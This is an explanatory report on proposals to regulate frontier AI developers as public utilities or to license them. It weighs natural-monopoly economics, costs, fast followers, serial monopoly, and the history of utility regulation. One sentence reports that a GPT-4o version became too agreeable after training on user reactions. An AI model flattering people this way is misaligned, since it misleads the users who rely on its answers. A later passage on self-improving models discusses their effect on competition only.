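# Public-utility regulation and licensing for frontier AI developers

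## What does it mean to regulate an AI developer as a utility or to license it?

Public-utility regulation is ongoing government control over the prices, quality, access terms or structure of a company that provides an essential service. A license is official permission that a firm needs to carry on an activity, and the government can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. American governments have long regulated railroads, telephone networks and electricity suppliers as utilities, and they license banks and nuclear power plants. Since 2023, scholars, politicians and some AI companies have proposed utility regulation, licensing or both for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

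Advocates of utility rules worry about the power that a few developers may gain over their customers and competitors, while advocates of licensing worry about what a sufficiently capable model could do, or help someone do, regardless of who built it. The utility idea has spread well beyond law schools. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Sitaraman (2026) found it in publications as different as the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and the news agency Reuters.

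### The AI supply chain

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers, and a rule that suits one may make no sense for another. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides this chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

Training and running a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, many of them at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for images, do this well. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use; Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates of its share, ranging from 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the smallest chips. Each machine costs up to $200 million. In *The AI Technology Stack*, Narechania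 (2025) still names these three companies as dominant.

Few businesses buy and run such chips themselves. They rent computing capacity from cloud providers, which own the data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67 percent of businesses' worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to market research reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Quarterly spending then rose from $143 billion to $168 billion, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) listed SpaceX and Anthropic as newcomers among the ten largest providers. Anthropic is best known for developing models, so its arrival is a sign that firms are not confined to one layer.

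Developers in the model layer gather and clean data, train models on it, and offer those models to customers in one of two ways. Most proprietary models are available only through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, but the customer never holds the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it.

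Most people think of applications when they think of AI. Narechania and Sitaraman trace one example down the chain as it stood when they wrote. A person typed a question into ChatGPT, an application, which passed it to GPT-4, a model. GPT-4 ran in Microsoft's cloud, which used chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

Three companies lead the model layer in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the spring, Goldstein and Salib (2026) listed the same three in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* and added "maybe xAI", Elon Musk's AI company. They placed Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen behind this group. The open models from these three developers roughly match what the leaders had six months earlier. Google also designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three big clouds and owns a search engine and an office suite, so a rule for the model layer would bind only part of its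 business. Kornbluh (2026), a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, objects to this reach in *Democracy should have the keys* because, in her view, a handful of AI companies control more of the supply chain than any technology companies did before them.

### Natural monopoly

The classic economic case for utility regulation starts from cost. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the total cost of producing a quantity Q, and divide that quantity between two firms so that Q = Q₁ + Q₂. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every such division,

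C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. The simplest case is a business that pays a large fixed cost F once and a constant cost c per unit, so that C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms supplying the same total Q would together spend 2F + cQ, which is F more than a single firm would spend, however they divided the customers.

For an AI developer, F is mostly the cost of training a model, and c is the cost of computing one more answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $2 billion and answering all the market's questions for a year costs another $1 billion. One developer could serve the whole market for $3 billion, while two developers, each training an equally good model, would spend a total of $5 billion to provide the same answers.

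Goldstein and Salib illustrate the consequence with a factory large enough to make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a rival built a second one, the two would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of making one more ball, and neither would earn back what it spent on its factory. Knowing this, the rival stays away, and the owner of the single factory can charge far more than its costs. In such a market, competitors either waste money or never enter. The traditional remedy is to accept the single firm and have a public authority control what it charges and whom it serves.

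This condition concerns costs and does not predict how many firms a market will have. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, but that the potential market is so large that more than one developer might survive. Several firms can each earn back F if sales are large enough, though society then pays F several times. The repeated spending has some benefit when the products differ, because a customer may find one model better at law and another better at programming. The inequality can also fail at large volumes if the cost of each additional answer rises as chips and electricity run short. Whether frontier AI meets the condition at all is disputed, as the title of Goldstein and Salib's essay shows.

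### What makes a business a utility

Lawmakers have always applied utility regulation to more than natural monopolies. At various times, American law has treated wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurers and blacksmiths who shod horses as utilities. Sitaraman compares utilities to a family whose members resemble one another but don't all share any one trait, and he names three common features.

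A utility is usually an input to other activities, as electricity is to lighting and refrigeration, or a railroad is to selling grain. It also tends to be a service rather than a good, which gives its provider a particular kind of power over customers it refuses. A farmer refused by the railroad cannot buy a neighbor's journey the way he could buy a neighbor's plow if a shop refused to sell him one. Competition also works poorly in the industry. The reasons include natural monopoly; network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it; high costs of switching to another provider; and the need for providers to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

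Access to a frontier model through an API easily fits the first two features. Other businesses build on it, and they cannot store its answers for later use or resell them to a competitor the developer has cut off. An open-weight model fits less well, because a customer who has downloaded it no longer depends on the developer's willingness to serve. Whether AI developers meet the third feature, that competition works poorly, depends on the same questions about costs and rivals that divide economists over natural monopoly.

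Sitaraman's list does not include selling by the meter, which matters for interpreting a remark that he and others quote from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an infrastructure conference that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington on March 11, 2026, Altman foresaw a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from OpenAI on a meter (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*; coverage in Lichtenberg (2026), *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He was explaining how OpenAI makes money, having just said that its business is selling tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure and price a model's work. He then warned that if computing capacity fell short, society might start to ration it by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly, and he proposed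 to "flood the market" instead.

Altman was therefore describing a business model in that remark, not asking for regulation. Later in the same conversation he did say that society should set the rules and limits for AI through the democratic process, and that companies like his are moving into the role of critical infrastructure. There he was asking for public rules about how the technology is used, but not for a commission to set OpenAI's prices.

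### Antitrust, utility regulation, licensing and public ownership

Governments that worry about a powerful company have several instruments, and debates about AI often run them together.

Antitrust law forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, such as buying up rivals or conspiring with them. An enforcer must usually prove a violation in court. The best-known American case ended with the breakup of AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, in the 1980s. Vipra and Korinek cite it as a model for splitting up AI companies if milder measures fail. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust will be enough. Cases take years, each concerns particular defendants, and a market may have changed irreversibly by the time of judgment. American courts have also narrowed the law. In 2009 the Supreme Court heard a complaint from internet providers that rented lines from AT&T while competing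 with it. They said AT&T charged them a high wholesale price and its own retail customers a low one, so that they could not make a profit. The Court held that antitrust law did not require AT&T to deal with them in the wholesale market at all. A model developer that sells to the makers of rival applications could squeeze their profits in the same way.

Utility regulation applies in advance to every company in a defined class, whether or not any of them has done wrong. For example, a neutrality rule would require AI developers to treat similarly placed customers alike in access, price and quality. Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan proposed such a rule in January 2026 for developers whose models start-ups depend on. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, summarizes their argument that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google act as gatekeepers that can pick winners among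 the firms that build on them. If the rule also covered a developer's own applications, it would forbid the squeeze without requiring proof of intent to monopolize.

Licensing requires a company to show that its activity is safe before it starts. In the United States, a firm must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a nuclear power station will be safe before operating it. A license for frontier AI would work the same way: a developer would need approval before training a model or before releasing it. Members of Congress have proposed versions of this, but none has become law yet.

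Under public ownership, the government provides the service itself. The Vanderbilt group's papers include a plan to turn data centers left idle by a financial crash into a public cloud, and a survey of government-led AI programs in nine countries. If private companies continue to sell the same service, the government's version is a public option. The term "public AI" can mislead, because the Ash Center, a policy institute at Harvard, uses it both for publicly owned computing and models and for utility-style regulation of private firms, which does not change who owns them.

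Utility regulation and licensing are the easiest of the four to confuse, partly because a single statute can contain both. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators may need to license AI businesses on condition that they follow rules about safety, prices and service quality, which would use the license to impose utility regulation. But the usual reason for utility regulation is a company's economic power, while the reason for licensing is the danger of what it does. A local water company faces price control because its customers have no other supplier. A drug maker needs approval for a new medicine, even if competitors sell similar ones, because the medicine might hurt people. The owner of a nuclear power station may face both, with one authority inspecting the reactor and another reviewing the electricity rates.

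In AI, either of the two grounds can just as easily apply without the other. A start-up with no customers might train a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a neutrality rule would not reduce that danger. Nor would a safety license limit the prices of a developer that came to dominate the sale of a harmless but indispensable model.

Any of these regimes needs someone to run it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the United States for governing AI with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes and industries. They compare the result to software that programmers have patched too often, and they want Congress to rebuild the legal foundations and create a new expert agency.

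### Why concentration matters for safety

Economic power and danger are different grounds for regulation, but Vipra and Korinek describe two ways the number of developers affects safety.

In a competitive market, the fear of losing dissatisfied buyers keeps sellers careful. A firm without serious rivals faces less of this pressure, so Vipra and Korinek want regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability. Narechania and Sitaraman add that buyers with few alternatives may be stuck with a faulty model. They imagine a single medical model that gives plausible but wrong diagnoses during a pandemic, when no other firm can provide a replacement.

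The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Buyers notice outages and wrong answers, and they may notice a leak of their data. They have much less reason to punish a developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime, because the harm falls on someone else. Competition would not have prevented that harm, so the need for a rule does not come from a lack of competition.

A few firms are also easier to supervise than many. An inspector can get to know the laboratories and safety staff of three companies, but not of three hundred. Vipra and Korinek connect this with the fear that developers racing against close competitors will release models early and skimp on safety research. On that view, a single responsible developer would be safer than many rushed ones.

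They also give reasons to doubt this. A company with monopoly profits can spend more on computing power and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If much of the economy relies on one model, a flaw in that model affects everything that relies on it. And a small group of very rich firms is well placed to make its regulator serve the firms' interests, which economists call regulatory capture.

All of this is reasoning from economic theory, and the market has changed since Vipra and Korinek made the argument. Their later article, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), describes fierce competition among the leading developers, though it still identifies economies of scale that may concentrate the industry over time. While three companies compete closely, a dissatisfied customer can switch, so the case for regulation as a substitute for customer pressure is weaker than it would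 be with a single leader. Supervising developers at the frontier is easy for now, but supervision becomes harder with every developer that can reproduce the leaders' models a few months later.

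## Is the frontier model market a natural monopoly?

Developers keep secret most of the figures needed to establish whether one of them could serve the whole market for frontier models more cheaply than several could, so economists and lawyers have argued from rough estimates. They agree that training a frontier model is expensive and that answering one more question is cheap, but disagree about how large the training cost is relative to other costs and how long a developer keeps the lead it has paid for.

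### The case for natural monopoly

Narechania made the argument before ChatGPT came out. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), he concluded that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong. His reasoning about cost concerns the average. If training costs F and each answer costs c, a developer that supplies Q answers pays an average of

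F/Q + c

per answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. A developer that sells a billion answers pays about a dollar for each, while one that sells a trillion pays a fifth of a cent. The larger developer can charge less than its rival's costs and still make a profit.

Narechania's second argument is that the first application in a market collects customers' questions and reactions before any competitor can. Its developer can use this data to improve the product, which attracts more customers and so more data. Where a natural monopoly exists, he thinks public oversight usually works better than competition, and he would use it against intrusive data collection and biased results as well as high prices.

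He also conceded a weakness, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote. Software's fixed costs are high compared with the cost of distributing it, but small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competing software companies waste less money than competing electricity companies would. That point is harder to defend now than it was in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, and later models have cost more. Notes to a later interview with Narechania, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, mention a "natural oligopoly", where rising costs leave room for only a few companies.

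Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to general-purpose models in September 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead. They added economies of scope, since a company that has trained one model can adapt it both to plan holidays and to find errors in code for much less than two specialized companies would spend on separate models. They also wrote that a newcomer would struggle to get computing power, engineers and technical knowledge. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Few engineers could build frontier models, and a newcomer would have to hire some away from the leaders. OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and design of their best models. Vipra and Korinek concluded that a single producer would be best on efficiency grounds alone, though it would have great market power.

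Vipra and Korinek, however, expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, because many more engineers can build such models and training them takes fewer and older chips.

They advised antitrust authorities to keep the frontier contestable, meaning open to new entrants, by watching for exclusive cloud contracts, purchases of young rivals and prices set below cost to drive others out. They also advised regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like utilities and set standards for prices, quality, safety and equal access. Recommending both makes sense only if entry is possible but rare, because customers would not need utility-style standards if entry were easy, and antitrust enforcement would achieve nothing if it were impossible.

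Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, of the American research institute RAND, tested the market more systematically in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). Their criteria were a uniform product, economies of scale, economies of scope, network effects, and sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. They counted computing equipment, training data and research as fixed costs, and the computing used to answer questions as a less significant variable cost.

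Frontier developers easily meet the criteria on scale, scope and sunk costs. Training costs are sunk because a developer that leaves the market cannot resell an outdated model for what it cost to train. It is much less certain that developers meet the criteria on uniformity and network effects, and later critics of the natural monopoly argument have concentrated on those two.

### After rivals caught up with GPT-4

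A year after Vipra and Korinek described a market with one leader, the leader had company. In their revised paper of October 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies whose models beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people choose the better of two models' answers. The ranking turns these choices into scores, using a method from chess. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its probability of winning a comparison is

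1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

In September 2024 the leading models were close substitutes for most customers. OpenAI's best model had an estimated 52 percent chance of beating Google's, which ranked second, and a 57 percent chance of beating Meta's, which ranked fifth. Its estimated chance of beating the original GPT-4, which was rated 130 points lower, was only 68 percent.

Korinek and Vipra thought pricing was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Observers had noted that developers barely covered the cost of running their models. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

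Korinek and Vipra were still concerned about market concentration. Many digital platform markets also began with a first mover, rapid entry and years of heavy losses. Eventually most competitors gave up, and one or a few survivors took the market and raised their profits, which economists call tipping. Korinek and Vipra saw the same economies of scale and customer inertia in AI, but weaker network effects, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

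The cost of a frontier model also changes faster than a platform's costs did. Spending on computing for frontier training had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. The market can support fewer developers if spending keeps growing faster than sales, and more if sales grow faster. Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would happen, but they suspected that rising costs had already pushed some smaller developers to sell their businesses. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its founders, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

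### Fast followers and falling training costs

Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly argument. Their main evidence is that some developers, called fast followers, match a leader's earlier capability some months later at much lower cost. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib write that V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost about twenty times as much, and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time.

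Critics replied that the $5 million figure left out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about the same sum because DeepSeek has published its methods. They put V3 a year after GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 21 months before V3.

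They give two reasons why followers will keep catching up. The first is that training methods are improving. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two.

The second reason is the power law that relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power and the exponent is only an illustration. A developer that uses a tenth of the leader's computing power then has an error only 12 percent higher, while the leader would need about a million times as much computing power to halve its own error. A rival can therefore come close to the leader's performance for much less money. But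 measured error is not the same as usefulness. If only the leader's model can finish a week-long engineering task without a mistake, customers may pay far more for it than a 12 percent difference in error would suggest.

Whether catching up is cheap also depends on how far behind a follower is willing to be. Suppose that spending on the leading model grows 3.1-fold each year, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves every eight months. The model that led six months ago then cost 57 percent as much as today's leader, and better methods have since cut the cost of matching it by about 40 percent. A follower six months behind must therefore spend about a third as much as the leader, while one a year behind spends about a ninth and one two years behind little more than one percent. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 after 21 months for less than the roughly $16 million that the halving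 rule alone would imply. Even so, a third of a frontier budget is a serious barrier for most companies, and that amount rises every year as frontier budgets grow.

Goldstein and Salib imagine that the cost of laying railroad track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. Competitors would soon have built second lines cheaply, and the money wasted on duplicate track would have become trivial. The comparison fits customers who need only a fixed level of capability, but not those who always want the best model, because building that model gets more expensive each year.

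### User data and differentiated products

The critics have a stronger case on user data. Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now improve their models mostly by reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress depends on engineers who design good problems and virtual environments, so having many customers helps little. Too much training on customers' reactions can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of its GPT-4o model became too agreeable.

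User data might matter again for some kinds of work. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's job by directing a person over a video link. But they see little evidence that the amount of such data, rather than training design, would limit progress.

Others agree that data is not decisive. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that competition authorities have overstated the advantage that data gives large platforms, and that acting on this fear too early could harm competition. Korinek and Vipra also say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough, a company that is behind gains more from each new batch than the leader does.

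Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023, however, that the simulated environments and self-play used in reinforcement learning replace data with computing power, which makes computing a more important barrier to entry. The change in training methods has therefore weakened Narechania's argument about data and strengthened his argument about fixed costs.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI models are not all alike. One may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and some people prefer the personality of Anthropic's Claude to that of ChatGPT. Customers may therefore pay for more than one model, even if one is cheaper or better on average. The market would then not meet RAND's criterion of a uniform product, and several developers could survive.

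The argument that product differences protect several developers is difficult to reconcile with the fast-follower argument. A follower limits the leader's prices only if customers treat the two models as substitutes, and product differences protect developers only if customers don't. Both arguments can still be true, but of different customers. A company that sorts routine emails can switch to the cheapest adequate model, so it buys in a competitive market. A team of programmers may insist on one developer's latest release, in which case competition may not limit the price it pays.

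### Working through the costs

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is not very expensive compared with the size of the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and about $5 billion for running ChatGPT with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. These figures show only rough proportions because they come from different years, with the running cost drawn from a 2024 report.

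One developer serving the whole market would spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running its model, for a total of $6 billion. If two equally good developers split the customers evenly, and running costs are proportional to output, each would spend $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on running its model, for a combined total of $7 billion. One firm is cheaper than two, so on these figures the market meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly. But the second developer raises total cost by only $1 billion, or about 17 percent.

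With V for the total running cost of the market, each extra developer adds a share of

F / (F + V)

to what a single firm would spend. The share is small when running costs are large compared with training. Goldstein and Salib say that the ratio of fixed costs to demand is what really matters for natural monopoly. That ratio determines whether several firms can survive and how much their duplication wastes, but the formal definition doesn't depend on it.

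McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, complains that theorists have turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn", possible to describe but never found, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly. In AI, the formal condition is too broad, because almost any software with a development cost would meet it. Whether to regulate depends on how much duplicated development costs, how long the duplication lasts and what customers get in return.

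Revenue also limits how many developers can survive. At constant prices, total revenue R can support (R − V)/F equal firms, where V is the industry's total cost of running models and F is each firm's training cost. For example, $10 billion of revenue could support five firms that each take in $2 billion, spend $1 billion on training and $1 billion on running their model, and make no profit. Together they would spend $10 billion on work that one firm could do for $6 billion. If competition also pushed prices down, fewer than five would survive.

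Training budgets have grown a great deal, but developers rarely publish what a run costs, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. Korinek and Vipra cite Epoch's figure of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If costs grew 3.1-fold a year, a comparable run would cost about $3.9 billion in 2026.

There is better information on revenue. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion. If running costs are still about half of revenue, they come to about $12.5 billion. The table compares three versions of the calculation, in billions of dollars. The third assumes that OpenAI breaks even and treats its other $12.5 billion of spending as fixed costs.

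| What a second developer must repeat | Fixed cost | Running cost | One firm | Two firms | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, Goldstein and Salib's figures | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| One training run, 2026 estimate | 3.9 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 24% |
| All spending except running costs, if OpenAI breaks even | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50% |

In the second row, training has grown faster than sales, and the added cost has risen to about a quarter. The third row treats all of OpenAI's other spending, including failed experiments, staff and marketing, as a fixed cost. That overstates the fixed cost, because some of this spending grows with the number of customers and some of it builds models for later years. The assumption that OpenAI breaks even understates it. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier developers operate at a significant loss, probably because they invest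 so heavily in research and growth. Counting only the final training run would certainly understate the fixed cost too, because a developer also pays for the trial runs and research it uses to decide what to train, and a rival at the frontier can't skip them.

The estimate for a single run is uncertain too. In an interim version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put the cost of Gemini at $630 million, almost five times the figure they used seven months later. If the projection starts from $630 million, a training run in 2026 would cost nearly $19 billion and a second developer would add 60 percent.

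The cost of a second developer at the frontier is probably well above 17 percent. For a developer several months behind, it may be well below 17 percent, because a follower can avoid some of the research by learning from what the leader has published or sold.

Running costs might also not rise in proportion to output. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Competition Policy with Catherine Tucker*, the economist Catherine Tucker observed that AI in 2024 seemed to have high marginal costs as well as high fixed ones, unlike earlier digital products, though she expected this to be temporary. Since then, customers have begun to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use far more computing per task than chatbots. Higher running costs make F a smaller share of the total, which weakens the case for a single supplier. In a chip shortage,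 even the formal condition could fail. Goldstein and Salib note that airlines and power plants once looked like natural monopolies for similar reasons and turned out not to be.

### Market shares, prices and lags

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products received 39 percent of worldwide spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30 percent. Google had 7 percent, according to the market research that Korinek and Vipra cite.

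Comparable figures for 2026 are hard to find, as the OECD notes in its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The Information reported in March that Anthropic was narrowing the revenue gap with OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI's share has fallen since 2023.

The OECD counted 47 developers offering language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and developers typically stayed on it for only a few months.

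A developer can reach this frontier by selling a modest model very cheaply, so the eight developers on it are not necessarily all competing to build the most capable model. The number of leading developers may even have fallen. Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking placed five companies, including Meta, within 50 points of one another. Goldstein and Salib counted only three or four leaders by spring 2026, with Meta no longer among them. Two snapshots are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction that a few companies would lead, with many others just behind.

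Prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent between March 2023 and September 2024. In 2025 it charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Quality-adjusted OECD figures for the whole market show a fall of nearly 80 percent from January 2024 to April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen as much, because agents use many more tokens.

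A price fall of this size is hard to reconcile with a monopolist exploiting its customers, but it doesn't rule out market power, because even a monopolist would pass on some of the savings from better chips and methods. The margin between price and running cost would be more informative. In 2024 it seemed to be close to zero, and possibly negative. Prices below cost benefit customers now, but they are also typical of the early years of a market that comes to be dominated by one firm.

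Goldstein and Salib's six-month figure for the lag of open-weight models comes from a November 2024 magazine article. The comparison of DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4 gives a longer lag, though V3 was much better than GPT-4. Neither figure describes the lag in late 2026. Both are also measured from public release, so they understate the lead of a developer that uses a model internally for months before selling it.

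Open-weight models may also provide less independent competition than they appear to. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that their developers and users still need chips and cloud computing, which a few companies supply, and that dominant platforms have used open software to strengthen their own position. Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to the model layer, but they accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and that a company with power in another layer could capture much of the gain from cheap models.

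### Serial monopoly

The evidence on prices and lags suggests that one developer after another has a short monopoly. The developer with the best model can charge a high price for tasks that no other model can do. A few months later a rival's model can do them too, the price falls, and another developer takes the lead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point.

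Goldstein and Salib think a market with a few leaders and followers close behind may be close to ideal. They draw on the theory of growth through innovation for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In that theory, a company invests in a better product because it expects to earn unusually high profits until a competitor overtakes it. It has no reason to hurry if there is too little competition, and it can't recover its investment if there is too much. A few leaders with close followers would have both the prospect of profit and the pressure to keep innovating, so Goldstein and Salib want regulators to leave the market alone for now.

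Whether the reward is large enough depends on the length of the lead. A developer recovers its investment if

annual margin × length of lead in years ≥ F.

With Goldstein and Salib's figures, the margin is $10 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion a year, so a leader with all the sales would earn back $1 billion in about ten weeks. With the 2026 estimate for a single training run, it would need about 16 weeks. Recovering a full year's spending would take more than a year, because developers currently spend more than they take in, but a developer typically stays on the OECD's frontier for only a few months. Investors currently cover the shortfall between spending and revenue. If they stop, some leaders will have to spend less or leave the market, and one developer could then hold a long monopoly after a series of short ones.

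Both sides cite historical examples. Goldstein and Salib point to how quickly MySpace collapsed when Facebook arrived, and to Google's failure to dominate AI even though its researchers invented the architecture behind modern language models in 2017. Korinek and Vipra emphasize the digital platforms that survived. Facebook, which took MySpace's customers within a few years, has kept its position for well over a decade.

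A developer can also keep its commercial lead when its technical lead shrinks. By September 2024 OpenAI's rivals had nearly caught up in quality, yet OpenAI still had far more users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to its early start, and they warn that habit and flat monthly fees discourage people from trying other developers. Business customers who buy through an API can switch more easily, and common technical standards would make switching easier still.

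### Could automated research make a lead permanent?

Serial monopoly requires that followers keep catching up. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could stop this. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on the next one. If further progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader keeps pulling further ahead. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the company that owns it gains a large monopoly. The OECD also lists self-improving models among the risks to competition in this layer.

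The loop could widen the leader's advantage in capability even if it does not lengthen its lead in time. If the speed of a developer's progress depends only on how capable its own models already are, a follower six months behind stays six months behind, however much both accelerate. But the faster capability grows, the larger the gap those six months represent. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's model 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Customers may then see no substitute for the leader's model, even though the follower is no further behind in time.

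A lead would also grow in months if the leader had advantages beyond its model. Higher profits would let it buy more chips, which matter more as AI takes over research and progress depends less on how many scientists a company employs and more on how much computing power it has. The leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers, leaving rivals with weaker tools. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools and requiring developers to disclose how they design their models, although they accept that safety may rule this out for dangerous systems.

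Other forces would shorten the lead. A rival's engineers can use the models that developers sell to the public. Published research and open-weight models spread new methods, and a follower knows which approaches have worked. These forces let 14 companies overtake the original GPT-4 in 18 months. But models did only a little of the research then, so that record is weak evidence about a period in which they do most of it. The possibility that automated research keeps the leader ahead is the most serious one for the natural monopoly argument, because the leader's advantage would last even if training costs stayed small compared with sales.

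### Evidence that would settle the question

A breakdown of developers' spending would help most in answering this question. A second developer could add anywhere from 24 percent to more than 50 percent to what a single firm would spend, depending on how much of OpenAI's budget a competitor has to repeat. An authority with the power to demand accounts could quickly narrow this range. Vipra and Korinek proposed in 2023 that competition regulators regularly collect such figures, though their purpose was to detect predatory pricing.

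Economists could measure how long each monopoly lasts by taking a new model's price at release, subtracting its running cost, and tracking the margin as rivals match the model's abilities. If the margin disappears within months, competition from followers is pushing prices down. A margin that lasts for years after rivals have caught up would suggest that customers cannot or will not switch. If rivals stop catching up, economists could no longer make this comparison, but the rivals' failure to catch up would be evidence for the feedback loop.

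Researchers need a better measure of how far followers lag behind the leader than the date when an open-weight model passes an old benchmark. They could measure the time from the leader's first internal use of a model, rather than its release, until followers can do the tasks customers currently pay the most for. If the lag stayed near six months while the leader's sales grew faster than everyone else's, that would mean a six-month lead had become more valuable.

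Entry and exit would provide a slower test. New companies have reached the frontier before, as xAI did in 2024. If none does in the next few years while training costs keep rising, the market is probably moving toward the natural oligopoly that Narechania described. The clearest sign of tipping would be if prices for the best models rose after a leading developer failed or was sold, and no new company entered to bring them down.

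## How were telephone and electricity monopolies regulated, and how well did it work?

For most of the twentieth century, an American household could buy electricity from only one company and telephone service from only one other, and a public commission decided what each could charge. McNish notes that lawyers built this system before most people understood natural monopoly. Economists explained it later, and in the 1960s they began to measure whether it worked.

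### The bargain between utilities and the public

A utility received a territory where no rival could run wires. In return, it had to serve everyone there who was willing to pay, at prices a regulatory commission approved. The commission also supervised the quality of service. *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure* (2024) describes this as a social compact that protects investors as well as customers. Investors need protection because a company can't dig up its cables and use them elsewhere. Once the company has built a network, a government could force it to charge too little to recover the cost, and investors who expected that wouldn't fund the network.

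Before states regulated electricity, American cities relied on competing franchises, a looser arrangement that lasted from 1879 to 1907, according to a Cato Institute history of electricity regulation. Wisconsin and New York then created powerful state commissions. Wisconsin's, which other states copied, could fix rates, keep out new companies, and control what a utility built and what securities it issued. By 1922 nearly thirty states had set up commissions.

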